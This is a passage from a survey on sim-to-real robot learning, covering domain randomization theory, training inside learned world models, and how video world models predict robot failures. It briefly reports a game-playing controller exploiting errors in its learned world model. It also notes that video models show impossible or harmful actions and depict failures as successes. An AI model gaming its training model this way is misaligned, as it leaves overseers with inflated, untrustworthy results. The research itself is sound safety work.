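Most failures ended with a dropped cube or a move that took too long, and someone could start again. But testing on a real hand can still cause damage, and Andrychowicz and colleagues describe broken hardware as one of the main difficulties in their 2018 project.

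### A theory with a list of candidate simulators

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked when the method must work, as a matter of mathematics. In their simplest model there are *N* candidate simulators, each with its own transition model. They assume that one of the candidates, *M*\*, describes reality exactly, but nobody knows which. A rollout lasts *H* steps. Training finds the policy, with memory, that has the highest average reward when each candidate is equally likely. They then measure the sim-to-real gap as lost reward:

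$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{M^*} - V^{\pi}_{M^*}$$

The first term is the reward the best possible policy would get in the real world, and the second is the reward the trained policy gets there.

Suppose some policy loses at most *C* in every candidate. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most *C*, and its losses over all *N* candidates add up to at most *NC*. No loss can be negative, so the loss in the real world is at most *NC*. As in the ten-floors example, the factor *N* appears because all the loss can occur in one candidate without changing the average.

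To find a value for *C*, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that would do well in every candidate. When the candidates are clearly distinguishable, this policy first tries the actions whose results differ most between them. It rules out candidates until one is left, and then behaves optimally for that one. For candidates that may be nearly identical, they use a different construction and obtain this bound:

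$$\text{Gap} = O\big(D\sqrt{N^3 H \log(NH)}\big)$$

*D* is the greatest expected number of steps between any two states by the best route. The *O* means the formula leaves out a constant factor. The bound grows roughly with the square root of *H*, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero as rollouts get longer. Without memory, the policy can't identify which candidate it is in, and the worst-case loss grows in proportion to *H*.

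The bound describes long-run growth and gives little information about a particular robot. With ten candidates and 1,000 steps, the square root alone is about 3,000, but no policy can lose more than 1,000 if the reward per step is at most 1. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) adds that all known bounds of this kind assume a finite set of actions, while most robot controllers choose from a continuous range.

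A more serious limit for safety is the requirement that *D* be finite, which means that the agent can always get from any state to any other. A destroyed robot can't return to a working state. Chen and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails without this assumption, using an example that amounts to a choice of doors. The agent earns a reward at every step behind one door and nothing behind the others, and it can't leave the room it enters. Each candidate simulator has a different good door. Memory doesn't help, because nothing distinguishes the candidates until the agent has chosen. With ten doors, it chooses wrongly 90 percent of the time and loses all the remaining reward.

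The theorem therefore applies only to mistakes the agent can recover from and does not rule out irreversible harm. It also measures lost reward and has no separate safety budget.

### Fitting the randomization to recorded data

Standard domain randomization ignores any recordings of the real machine. Some methods adjust the ranges with repeated real trials, but those trials can be dangerous. In offline domain randomization, engineers use recordings that already exist. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a version that looks for the distribution of simulators under which the recorded events were most likely:

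$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\max_{\phi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\big]$$

Each of the *n* recordings contains a state *s*, the machine's action *a*, and the next state *s*′. *P_ξ* is the probability that simulator ξ assigns to that next state. The distribution *p_φ* is a bell curve over the simulator's properties, with centre and spread φ. Training then continues as before, with the properties drawn from the fitted curve instead of uniform ranges.

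Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the centre of the curve converges to the true properties and its spread shrinks to zero as recordings accumulate. They contrast this with uniform randomization, for which Chen and colleagues' bound grows as *N*³ log *N* in the number of candidates when these are clearly distinguishable. Fickinger and colleagues obtained this rate by tightening a step in Chen and colleagues' proof. But their main theorems concern the fitted distribution, and an engineer can't use convergence with unlimited data to work out how much the gap shrinks with the recordings at hand.

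The averaging argument shows why a good fit should help. If the program draws the true simulator half the time instead of one time in *N*, the trained policy's loss there is at most 2*C* instead of *NC*. In the ten-floors example, suppose recordings from the robot's workplace lead the program to draw the slippery floor half the time. The policy's average loss becomes 5, which is above the limit of 2, so training has to correct the policy.

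The same fit can make the robot less safe if the recordings come from dry floors and the robot later moves to a wet one. The fitted distribution gives the slippery floor almost no weight, and the policy passes with an even lower average cost than under uniform randomization. The proof assumes one fixed set of true properties, so it doesn't cover a robot whose surroundings change.

The recordings also have to include informative situations. Otherwise, as Fickinger and colleagues show, the fit can only narrow the candidates to a group that match the data equally well. If a robot has always walked too gently to slip, its recordings may look the same on a floor with moderate grip and on one with excellent grip. Recordings in which the robot slips or nearly slips are the most useful for learning where slipping begins, but collecting them may involve some of the risk that simulation was supposed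 to remove.

Fickinger and colleagues also consider the case in which no candidate matches reality. Fitting then selects the distribution that best explains the recordings. The real-world gap is at most the gap in the fitted model plus 4*H*²Δ, where Δ is the largest difference between the real and fitted next-state probabilities for any state and action. For a rollout of *H* = 1,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is informative only if Δ is below 0.00025, which a single badly modelled contact would exceed.

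### What wider ranges cost

Engineers who are unsure how widely to vary a parameter can widen its range as a precaution, but this slows training. The OpenAI hand needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn its task without randomization and about 100 years to reach the same performance with full randomization. Computing time rose from 1.5 hours to 50 hours.

Domain randomization can also make the finished policy perform worse. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained across very different physics may be too cautious on the actual robot because it chooses actions that are safe across the whole range. For example, a walking robot that has to be ready for ice will take short, slow steps on carpet. The paper recommends measuring the important properties first and randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty.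 *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* regards the caution as worthwhile when failures are expensive and the real conditions are unknown, and as wasted performance otherwise.

The Rubik's cube project seems to contradict this advice, because its policies improved on the real hand as the ranges grew. Memory may explain part of the difference, since a policy that can identify its surroundings doesn't need one cautious behaviour for all of them. Widening the ranges gradually also helped. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, training took longest on the widest ranges.

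Very wide ranges can also weaken the theoretical guarantee. For continuous properties, Chen and colleagues' bound involves dividing by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world. Widening a range beyond plausible values makes such draws rarer.

Engineers still set most ranges by trial and error. The bicycle robot team varied fewer properties than a comparable project but gave them wider ranges, which made the tuning manageable. Randomizing the motor settings had no clear benefit. Policies trained with and without randomization scored about the same in simulation, so the team couldn't tell from simulated scores whether the randomization was useful.

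### A variable that nobody listed

All these methods vary only the properties on the list. Every simulator treats any other property the same way, usually by leaving it out, and widening the ranges of the listed properties doesn't change this.

The 2018 hand had screw holes that the simulator did not include. An edge of the block sometimes caught in one, and the policy got stuck. Varying the block's size, weight and friction could not reproduce this, because no simulated hand had holes. The researchers also tried a ball, but the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suspected the screw holes again, or their failure to randomize any of the properties that govern rolling.

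Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) express this limit mathematically in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. They show that changing a simulator's properties has the same effect as adding certain extra torques at the robot's joints. The simulator's equations determine which patterns of extra torque are possible, and engineers can expect domain randomization to work only if the difference between simulation and reality is one of those patterns. For example, a simulator with a simplified motor model cannot reproduce some kinds of friction and lag inside real gears, whatever values engineers choose for its properties.

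To solve this, Cha and colleagues generate the extra torques with a small neural network. The network gets new random weights at the start of each rollout, so it disturbs the joints in a new pattern that depends on the robot's movement. They tested the method on a 180 cm, 100 kg humanoid and report that their policy handled unfamiliar conditions better than policies trained with existing methods. Random torques can imitate many errors in the simulation of motors and contacts without anyone having to specify those errors, but they can't add a missing object to the scene.

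## Training inside learned world models

A world model learns from recordings, so nobody has to list what it contains. If the recordings show cups breaking, the model can learn to predict broken cups without anyone programming the physics of porcelain. Without such examples, its predictions about dropped cups depend on the most similar events in the recordings.

### From recordings to a policy

Training in imagination usually goes as follows:

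1. A person, a program or an untrained agent acts in the real world, and a computer records the observations and actions.
2. A neural network, the encoder, learns to compress each observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers.
3. Another network learns to predict the next list of numbers from the earlier ones and the action. It often also predicts the reward and whether the episode ends.
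4. The policy acts inside this model. Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next one, which produces a rollout.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to favour actions that led to high predicted reward.
6. In some systems, the improved policy then acts in the real world to collect more recordings, and the process repeats.

For an agent that plays a video game, the game itself takes the place of the real world in steps 1 and 6.

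In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an early version of this design from ideas that go back to 1990. They recorded 10,000 rollouts of a program driving at random in a car racing game. An encoder compressed each frame to 32 numbers, and a second network learned to predict the probabilities of different next frames. These two networks had about 4.8 million adjustable numbers in total, while the controller that steered the car had only 867. The controller practised in the game itself. In a later experiment with the shooting game Doom, the controller practised entirely inside a learned model of the game, where it sometimes learned to exploit the model's errors.

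Random play was enough for these games. Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to need step 6, because an agent can reach some parts of its world only after it has learned some skill. They suggested rewarding the agent for going where the model's predictions are worst, since recordings from those places may improve the model. This would be risky on a physical machine, because the agent would seek out situations where the model is least able to predict harm.

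### The Dreamer design

Dreamer is a series of algorithms, begun in 2019, that applies this design to many games and robots. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, describe its main parts:

$$\text{encoder: } s_t \sim \text{enc}(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, x_t) \qquad \text{dynamics: } s_t \sim \text{dyn}(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad \text{reward: } r_t \approx \text{rew}(s_{t+1})$$

The encoder combines the sensor readings *x* with the previous state and action to produce a compressed state *s*. The dynamics network has to predict that state without the readings. An imagined rollout has no readings, so only the dynamics network can supply its states. A decoder can turn these states back into images for people to inspect, but training the policy doesn't require it. Skipping the decoder saves enough computation that one graphics processor can handle a batch of about 16,000.

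A further network, the critic, estimates the total future reward from any state. Each imagined rollout lasts *H* = 16 steps, and the critic accounts for everything after that:

$$V_t = r_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}\big), \qquad V_H = v(s_H)$$

Here *v* is the critic's estimate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the calculation relies on imagined rewards instead of the critic. For a robot that acts 20 times a second, 16 steps last 0.8 seconds. A danger that takes longer to develop affects the policy only through the critic's estimate.

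Wu and colleagues prevented the policy's training for reward from altering the world model, because otherwise the model's predictions would become incorrect and too optimistic.

### Robots that keep making real mistakes

Dreamer normally includes step 6, so the agent continues to explore in the real world. Wu and colleagues used Dreamer to train a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, without a physics simulator. The robot started on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later, and walked after about an hour. A standard algorithm without a world model learned only to roll over in the same time.

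Imagined practice reduced how much real practice the robot needed, but the robot still fell on its back during training. The researchers gave it a protective shell, filtered out rapid commands that could damage its motors, and moved it when it reached the end of the training area. They warn that hours of learning on hardware cause wear that may require repairs.

Continued practice also lets a robot adapt. When the researchers began pushing the A1 with a pole, it learned within 10 minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. One of their robot arms, which had trained at night, performed much worse when sunlight fell across the scene at dawn, then recovered after about five hours of further practice. An agent that had stopped learning could not have recovered this way, but recovering required more trial and error in the real world.

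Game-playing agents can learn by trial and error without risk. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes a version of Dreamer that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Every agent in the experiment found them within 100 million steps of play. At the game's 20 updates a second, that would be about 58 days of trial and error in the game itself.

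### Learning only from recordings

An agent that skips step 6 learns offline, entirely from existing recordings. Only offline learning removes the agent's own exploration in the real world. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used it in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* to train Dreamer 4, which also had to find diamonds in Minecraft. They chose it because a partly trained policy is often unsafe to run on a physical robot.

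The training data was 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. The world model first learned to predict the videos. The policy then learned to imitate the contractors, and finally improved through reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitated behaviour.

Hafner and colleagues took another precaution to keep the world model from predicting success too often. Half of the training sequences showed a player completing one of the tasks, which helped the policy learn what success looks like. Because so many successes might have skewed the world model's predictions, they trained those predictions at this stage only on the other half, a uniform sample of all play.

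The finished agent played 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. It made an iron pickaxe, which a player needs to mine diamonds, in 29 percent of them and found diamonds in 0.7 percent. Another agent, built on Gemma 3, a general model for images and text, only imitated the contractors and made the pickaxe in 11 percent. Part of that gap came from Dreamer 4's world model, because imitation alone worked better when it started from that model than from Gemma 3. Imagined practice then raised the success rates further and made the agent faster, without any practice in the actual game. However, the agent still rarely found diamonds, and if a robot failed as often in the real world, some of its failures could do damage.

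### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses imagined rollouts to teach a robot arm to move objects without hitting obstacles. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. SafeDojo adds a safety cost, while other recent projects that train such policies inside video world models, including WMPO and WoVR, reward only task success.

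The policy first learns to imitate collision-free demonstrations. Each round of imagined practice then has five steps:

1. Starting from one image and instruction, the policy makes 16 attempts at the task inside the world model.
2. The world model, a video generator with 14 billion adjustable numbers, takes eight arm movements at a time and predicts eight frames of video. The next eight continue from there.
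3. A success predictor estimates from each frame whether the arm has completed the task.
4. A separate contact predictor estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each movement. It uses the model's current compressed state and the proposed movements, so it doesn't need the video that follows.
5. The program gives each attempt a reward *r* and a cost *c*, and adjusts the policy to favour the better attempts.

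The reward is an average over the whole attempt, but SafeDojo's cost averages only the 16 highest contact probabilities, so a short collision still raises the cost noticeably in a long, otherwise safe attempt. If an attempt has 240 steps, with certain contact in 16 of them and none in the rest, the cost is 1, while an average over all steps would be only 0.07.

The program scores attempt *i* by comparing it with the other attempts in its group:

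$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r} - \eta\,\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c}, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \eta + 0.05\,(\bar c - 0.2)\big)$$

The bars mark the group's averages, and σ measures how much the values vary within the group. The penalty weight η rises when the average predicted cost exceeds the budget of 0.2 and falls when the cost is below that. For example, an average cost of 0.6 raises η by 0.02, and one of 0.1 lowers it by 0.005. This resembles the automatic penalty that kept Minitaur from tilting too far, except that here both the cost and the events are predictions.

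The chosen policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget. The paper acknowledges that this does not show that the policy stays within a safety budget in reality. The penalty adjusts slowly and training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so the penalty's starting value affected the results. On one task, a starting value of 0.2 led to 58 percent safe success, and 0.6 led to 26 percent.

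Safe success means completing the task without touching an obstacle. The researchers measured it on SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 tasks in a physics simulator. At Level I, which the researchers used for training, the obstacles are close to the target object. At Level II, the obstacles are farther away but in the arm's path. The table also gives the average share of attempts without a collision across the 16 tasks, whether or not the arm completed the task.

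| Method | Level I: safe success | Level I: no collision | Level II: safe success | Level II: no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SafeDojo's starting policy) | 39.0% | 63.9% | 43.4% | 70.6% |
| AEGIS (filters the policy's commands) | 28.5% | 81.5% | 30.5% | 88.5% |
| SafeVLA (trial and error without a world model) | 45.0% | 71.3% | 49.5% | 75.9% |
| SafeDojo | 53.25% | 72.8% | 49.6% | 73.8% |

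At Level I, SafeDojo's safe success rate was 8.25 percentage points above that of SafeVLA, the best of the other methods. The two avoided collisions about equally often, so most of this lead came from completing more tasks. Imagined practice helped less at Level II, where the obstacles were in places that the training had not covered. SafeDojo's gain over its own starting policy shrank from 14 points to 6, its lead over SafeVLA almost disappeared, and it collided slightly more often than SafeVLA.

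SafeDojo's advantage is clearer in how many collisions training required. SafeVLA made 4,282 unsafe attempts while learning one group of four tasks, while SafeDojo's recordings for a group included 750. All of these collisions happened in a simulator, so reducing them didn't prevent damage to real equipment.

The researchers tested five tasks on real Franka robot arms, with a box in the way and ten trials per task. SafeDojo completed 70 percent of the trials without touching the box, compared with 36 percent for SafeVLA and 10 percent for the imitation policy. WoVR, which has a world model but no safety cost, completed 66 percent of its trials but only 22 percent without contact. This is good evidence that the separate cost matters, although each method had only 50 trials. The paper doesn't report how often the arm hit the box in trials where it didn't complete the task.

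### Where the knowledge of danger comes from

SafeDojo's contact predictor learned from 1,500 recordings for each group of four tasks, 750 of them with collisions. All the collisions took place in a physics simulator, which can detect contact automatically. For the real arms, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe recordings. This approach avoided crashing real arms, but it required first building a simulator with suitable obstacles. The recordings mark only whether contact occurred, so brushing against a cardboard box counts the same as hitting a pan of hot oil.

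Other systems learn about danger from the agent's own mistakes. SafeDreamer adds a safety cost to Dreamer. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025), it plans by imagining many sequences of actions and choosing high-reward ones among those whose predicted cost is below a limit. It achieved the best results on image-based tasks in the Safety Gym benchmark. But like Dreamer, it gathers experience by acting in its environment.

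Latyshev and colleagues describe a conflict that all such systems face. Learning an accurate model requires visiting potentially unsafe states, but an agent could avoid every unsafe state only if it already knew all the hazards. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026), the agent checks its actions in a world model, but it first takes 30,000 random steps to collect training data for that model. The part that predicts danger then trains on a balanced mix of safe and unsafe states. Collecting those unsafe states on a physical robot would risk real damage.

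People can supply some of this knowledge instead. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which generates imagined behaviour and asks a person to label it as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from the answers. To choose a rollout τ to ask about, the program solves:

$$\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + w \log p(\tau)$$

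*J* measures how useful the answer would be, *p* is the probability of the rollout according to the world model, and *w* sets how realistic the rollout has to be. ReQueST uses four versions of *J*, which favour rollouts on which several reward models disagree, rollouts with high predicted reward, rollouts with low predicted reward, and rollouts unlike any the person has already labelled. The high-reward rollouts expose bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good.

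Reddy and colleagues tested this with programs that stood in for people and always gave the right label. In one test, the agent had to cross a square area with a trap in one corner, but during training it always started in the opposite corner. Methods that collected labels only for states the agent had visited never learned about the trap, and their trained agents entered it 75 percent of the time. ReQueST could collect labels for any position, including the trap, and its trained agent never entered the trap. The researchers set *w* to zero for this test, which works on a map where every position makes sense. For images from a racing game, realistic rollouts worked best.

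The world model behind ReQueST must still be trained on recorded behavior. Reddy and colleagues collected theirs by taking random actions, which can lead to unsafe states. They suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried this with real people. Their agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional game without falling off the edge of the arena. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the game while trying to avoid the edge, and the researchers trained a world model on the recordings. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching clips generated by the world model and drawing a curve for each to show how good or bad each moment was. They drew negative values whenever the agent came close to the edge.

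Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, in which the agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. But the ReQueST agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three. When the researchers repeated the process without the recordings that contained falls, the finished agent was about equally safe.

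A person can also look for danger inside the model. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a user drives a car in a learned copy of a racing game for a few minutes, including onto the grass and into potholes. The user then compares pairs of clips and can give a safety reason for each choice. In one suggested setting, an ordinary preference counts as 0.75 and a preference with a safety reason counts as 1. In tests with real users, the reasons could make the finished agent much safer, but they sometimes worsened its performance or another aspect of its safety.

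### Dangers that nobody recorded

In the apple experiment, the safe recordings showed the edge of the arena, and the contractors already knew what would happen beyond it. The agent learned to stay away from the edge, so the world model never had to predict a fall. The experiment therefore doesn't show that safe recordings alone are enough to teach an agent about danger.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that some situations change from safe to unsafe almost instantly, as when a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor opens its gripper. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups and hoping that the model generalizes to porcelain. People also have to recognize the danger when they see it, which may become harder as AI systems find subtler ways to cause harm.

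Hafner and colleagues tested a similar kind of generalization in Minecraft. A world model trained only on video from the game's ordinary surface world predicted scenes poorly in the Nether, an underworld full of lava and red blocks. The researchers then added video of the Nether and another unusual region, the End, without the players' button presses. On two measures of how closely predicted images matched real ones in those regions, the model now achieved 76 and 80 percent of the improvement that came from training with all the button presses. Once trained on video of these regions, the model could predict the effects of actions there, even though that video came without button presses.

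Training inside a learned world model can combine recorded consequences in new ways, such as when the model predicts a collision with a familiar box on an unfamiliar route. If a danger is missing from the recordings, the model has to generalize from what they do contain, and they can't be used to check its prediction. For example, a model trained on recordings in which every cup is plastic may predict that a dropped porcelain cup will bounce.

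## How well current video world models predict failures

A generated video can look real, with the right lighting, shadows and robot arm motion, yet show a porcelain cup bouncing off a stone floor when it should break. A simulator for safety tests has to show a miss, spill or collision whenever the robot's actions would cause one.

Video world models, such as the one in SafeDojo, are usually trained to match recorded images across the whole frame. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives little weight to the small area where a gripper meets an object. A contact area of 10 by 10 pixels takes up about 0.15 percent of a 256 by 256 pixel image, so a model can get the contact wrong, and therefore the outcome, while its average error stays very low.

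*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well video quality predicts usefulness. It combined 16 measures of quality into one score for each of 14 models. The score correlated closely with people's ratings of the videos (0.825, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). It correlated less with the videos' value as training data for a robot (0.600) and least with success at planning a robot's actions (0.360). The last two figures are rough because they come from only six models.

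### The same actions in the model and in reality

The most direct way to test a video world model is to compare its prediction with what a real robot did. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for seven models in *WorldOracle*. They recorded four tasks: picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each model received the first image of a recording and the full list of the robot's movements, then generated the rest of the video. It never received the later real images, so it could not use them to correct its mistakes.

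In most of the recordings, a person controlled the robot or used their own hands. These recordings last about two minutes and contain many attempts, about 40 percent of which fail. In one failed attempt, the gripper closes without catching a piece of fruit, but the model's video shows a successful grasp.

To score such outcomes, the researchers marked the last frame of each attempt. GPT-5.5, a general AI model, wrote short statements that were true of the real frame, such as "The banana is on the table", then checked whether they were also true of the predicted frame. A separate score measures how closely the arm and the objects follow their real positions throughout the video. When people compared pairs of predictions, their preferences matched the benchmark's scores in 88 to 93 percent of cases.

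The table gives the results for the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other two models, JointControlVideo and OSCAR, predicted only human hands.

| Model | Outcomes, first 30 seconds | Outcomes, full recording | Positions, first 30 seconds | Positions, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
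| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

Every model did worse over the full recording. These five generate 5 to 25 frames at a time and start each new batch from their own earlier images, so errors carry forward. If a video wrongly shows a fruit in the gripper, the next attempt starts from that incorrect scene.

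All the models predicted the arm much better than the objects it handled. In the first 30 seconds, IRASim's position score was 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the objects, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. The list of movements largely determines where the arm goes, but the model has to predict whether a grasp holds. In one example, the predicted arm followed the real one well, but the video showed a drawer open that the real robot had closed.

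The models made these errors even though their training data included failures. Before the test, all five trained on 1,779 recordings of the same robot, in which about 20 percent of the attempts failed or went badly.

Duan and colleagues don't score failed attempts separately, so their results can't show how often a model depicts a failed attempt as a success. A model that showed every attempt succeeding would be right about 60 percent of the time, and four of the five models scored below that even in the first 30 seconds. The comparison is loose because the outcome score gives partial credit. If the gripper misses a banana while an apple and an orange lie untouched on the table, a video that shows it grasping the banana still gets two of the three statements about the fruit right.

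### Bias towards predicted success

Robot recordings mostly show people completing tasks, so in the training data a gripper that closes near a fruit nearly always lifts it. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, use the term optimism bias for the tendency to predict success when the actions should fail:

$$\text{Optimism bias} = P(\text{the video shows success} \mid \text{the actions fail in reality})$$

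In one study, researchers altered successful robot movements in six ways, for example by weakening the grip, opening the gripper too early or overshooting the object. Six of the 12 model versions they tested take motor commands as input, and these showed a failure for only 13 to 49 percent of the altered movements.

Further training on successful demonstrations made the smaller version of DreamDojo worse at predicting failures. The share of normal tasks it completed rose from 14 to 92 percent, but the share of failures it showed correctly fell from 49 to 23 percent. The larger version showed 13 percent of failures correctly both before and after the training.

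Yang and colleagues assumed from basic physics that the altered movements would fail. This assumption is risky. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran similarly altered movements in a physics simulator. Of 1,680 altered sequences, 1,196 still succeeded, although some of the changes were mild.

Xu and colleagues then tested a world model on the 484 sequences that failed. The model also outputs an estimate of success, which was above 0.5 for 80 percent of these failures. When the researchers added altered movements with confirmed outcomes to the training data, that share fell to between 30 and 43 percent across four training runs. In the run that reached 30 percent, false alarms on successful movements rose from 31 to 38 percent.

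A low optimism bias is useful only if the model can still recognize success, because a model can also avoid false successes by predicting failure almost every time. On another group of tasks, the same model predicted success for only 2.5 percent of the failing sequences but labelled 99 percent of the successful ones as failures.

The extra training also helped on a real robot arm that had to pick up and place a cup. After training on successes alone, the model's videos looked more like a success than like the recorded failure in 27 of 30 failing cases. Adding failures to the training data reduced this to 10 of 30.

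The researchers collected that data by running 90 failing sequences on the real arm, which would be dangerous with a robot that handles knives. The improvement with cups also didn't clearly carry over to cubes, so each task may need its own failure data. A physics simulator can supply some of it. *ProWorld* (2026) reports that training on simulated failures reduced false successes.

### Impossible and dangerous instructions

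Some video models take a written instruction instead of a list of movements. *RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven of these models pictures of a robot's workspace and instructions, some of which were impossible to follow. When one instruction mentioned a white cup that wasn't in the picture, two models added the cup to their videos and showed the robot trying to complete the task.

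People rated how fully each video completed its task, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Kling 2.6, a commercial model, averaged 0.84 on ordinary instructions and 0.73 on impossible ones. An engineer who relied on such videos could conclude that a robot can do a task the scene doesn't allow.

Li and colleagues also tested dangerous instructions. In one video, Kling 2.6 showed a robot making an attacking motion with a racket toward a person. They count this as a failure because they want models to suppress harmful behaviour. But if a robot's commands would make it swing a racket at someone, a simulator for safety tests has to show it, because replacing the attack with something harmless would hide the danger from the people running the test.

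These models generate the robot's movements from the instruction, so the test doesn't show how accurately they would predict the results of a real robot's commands.

### Testing Gemini Robotics policies in Veo

Google DeepMind used its video generator Veo to test policies for two-armed robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. They first fine-tuned Veo 2 on robot recordings. In each test, the policy received images from four simulated cameras and chose its next movements, and Veo generated the images that followed. This continued for eight seconds, then a person judged whether the robot had completed the task.

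The researchers tested eight policies on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, drawn from five tasks. They report that Veo ranked the policies accurately and that its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), such studies commonly use two measures, the correlation and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

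$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the model puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}]$$

Here *R* is a policy's real success rate, *n* is the number of policies, and the last factor is 1 if the model ranks a pair of policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking has an MMRV of 0. Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 50 percent of real trials, and the model swaps the last two. Their violations are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, which average to an MMRV of about 0.07.

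Choromanski and colleagues also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, soft toys or an unfamiliar object, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, Veo's ranking of these changes by difficulty had an MMRV of 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did badly, which made them hard to rank. Veo's predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones.

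The safety tests used edited scenes that contained a hazard. When the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", the video generated by Veo showed the gripper touching a person's hand. In another video, the robot closed a laptop without removing a pair of scissors. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. In these cases, Veo predicted dangerous behaviour without anyone putting a hand near the robot.

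The paper doesn't report how many hazardous scenes the researchers tried, how many warnings were false or how many dangers Veo missed. Both examples also depend mainly on where the arm goes, so Veo didn't need to predict whether the laptop's screen would crack. The models in *WorldOracle* predicted the arm's movement better than the movement of objects.

Contact with small objects remained difficult for Veo, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. Eight-second videos are also too short for many accidents to develop. Google had removed unsafe content from Veo's original training data, which may have left the model with fewer examples of accidents, although the researchers didn't test this. A generated video that shows no harm is therefore weak evidence that the policy is safe in that scene.

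### Ranking policies, estimating failure rates and training

The evidence best supports using video models to rank policies. An error that affects every policy equally leaves their order unchanged, so a model can rank policies well even if its estimated success rates are wrong. Ranking quality still depends on the model. Shang and colleagues compared two video models with a physics simulator across five policies. Ctrl-World's estimates followed the simulator's closely, while Cosmos-Predict 2.5's followed them less closely. Both models' estimates were too high.

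These rankings compare how often policies complete their tasks, and a policy can succeed often without being safe. In SafeDojo's tests, WoVR completed most of its trials but often touched the box, and a ranking by task success would not show those collisions.

Video models are not yet accurate enough to estimate absolute failure rates. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted success rates with those from a physics simulator for four policies on three tasks, each at two difficulty levels. The original model's estimates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, and an improved version's by 7.1. The original model's errors roughly followed a line:

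$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{actual success} + 0.087$$

The estimates were most misleading for the worst policies. A policy that always failed would get a predicted success rate of about 9 percent, while the prediction for one that always succeeded would be almost exactly right. Veo's estimates, by contrast, were too low, so engineers can't apply the same correction to every model.

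An average error of 7 points is far too large for verifying that a robot injures someone in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. Eighty rollouts are also too few, because even with a perfect model, 80 rollouts without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 4 percent.

Training a policy inside a video model can raise its success rate on real robots. Liu and colleagues first corrected their world model by comparing its videos with recordings of the same actions, including failed attempts. In simulation, the uncorrected model ranked a failing sequence above a successful one about 29 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for the corrected model. On four real tasks, policies trained in the corrected model succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the starting policy, while those trained in the uncorrected model gained about 8 points.

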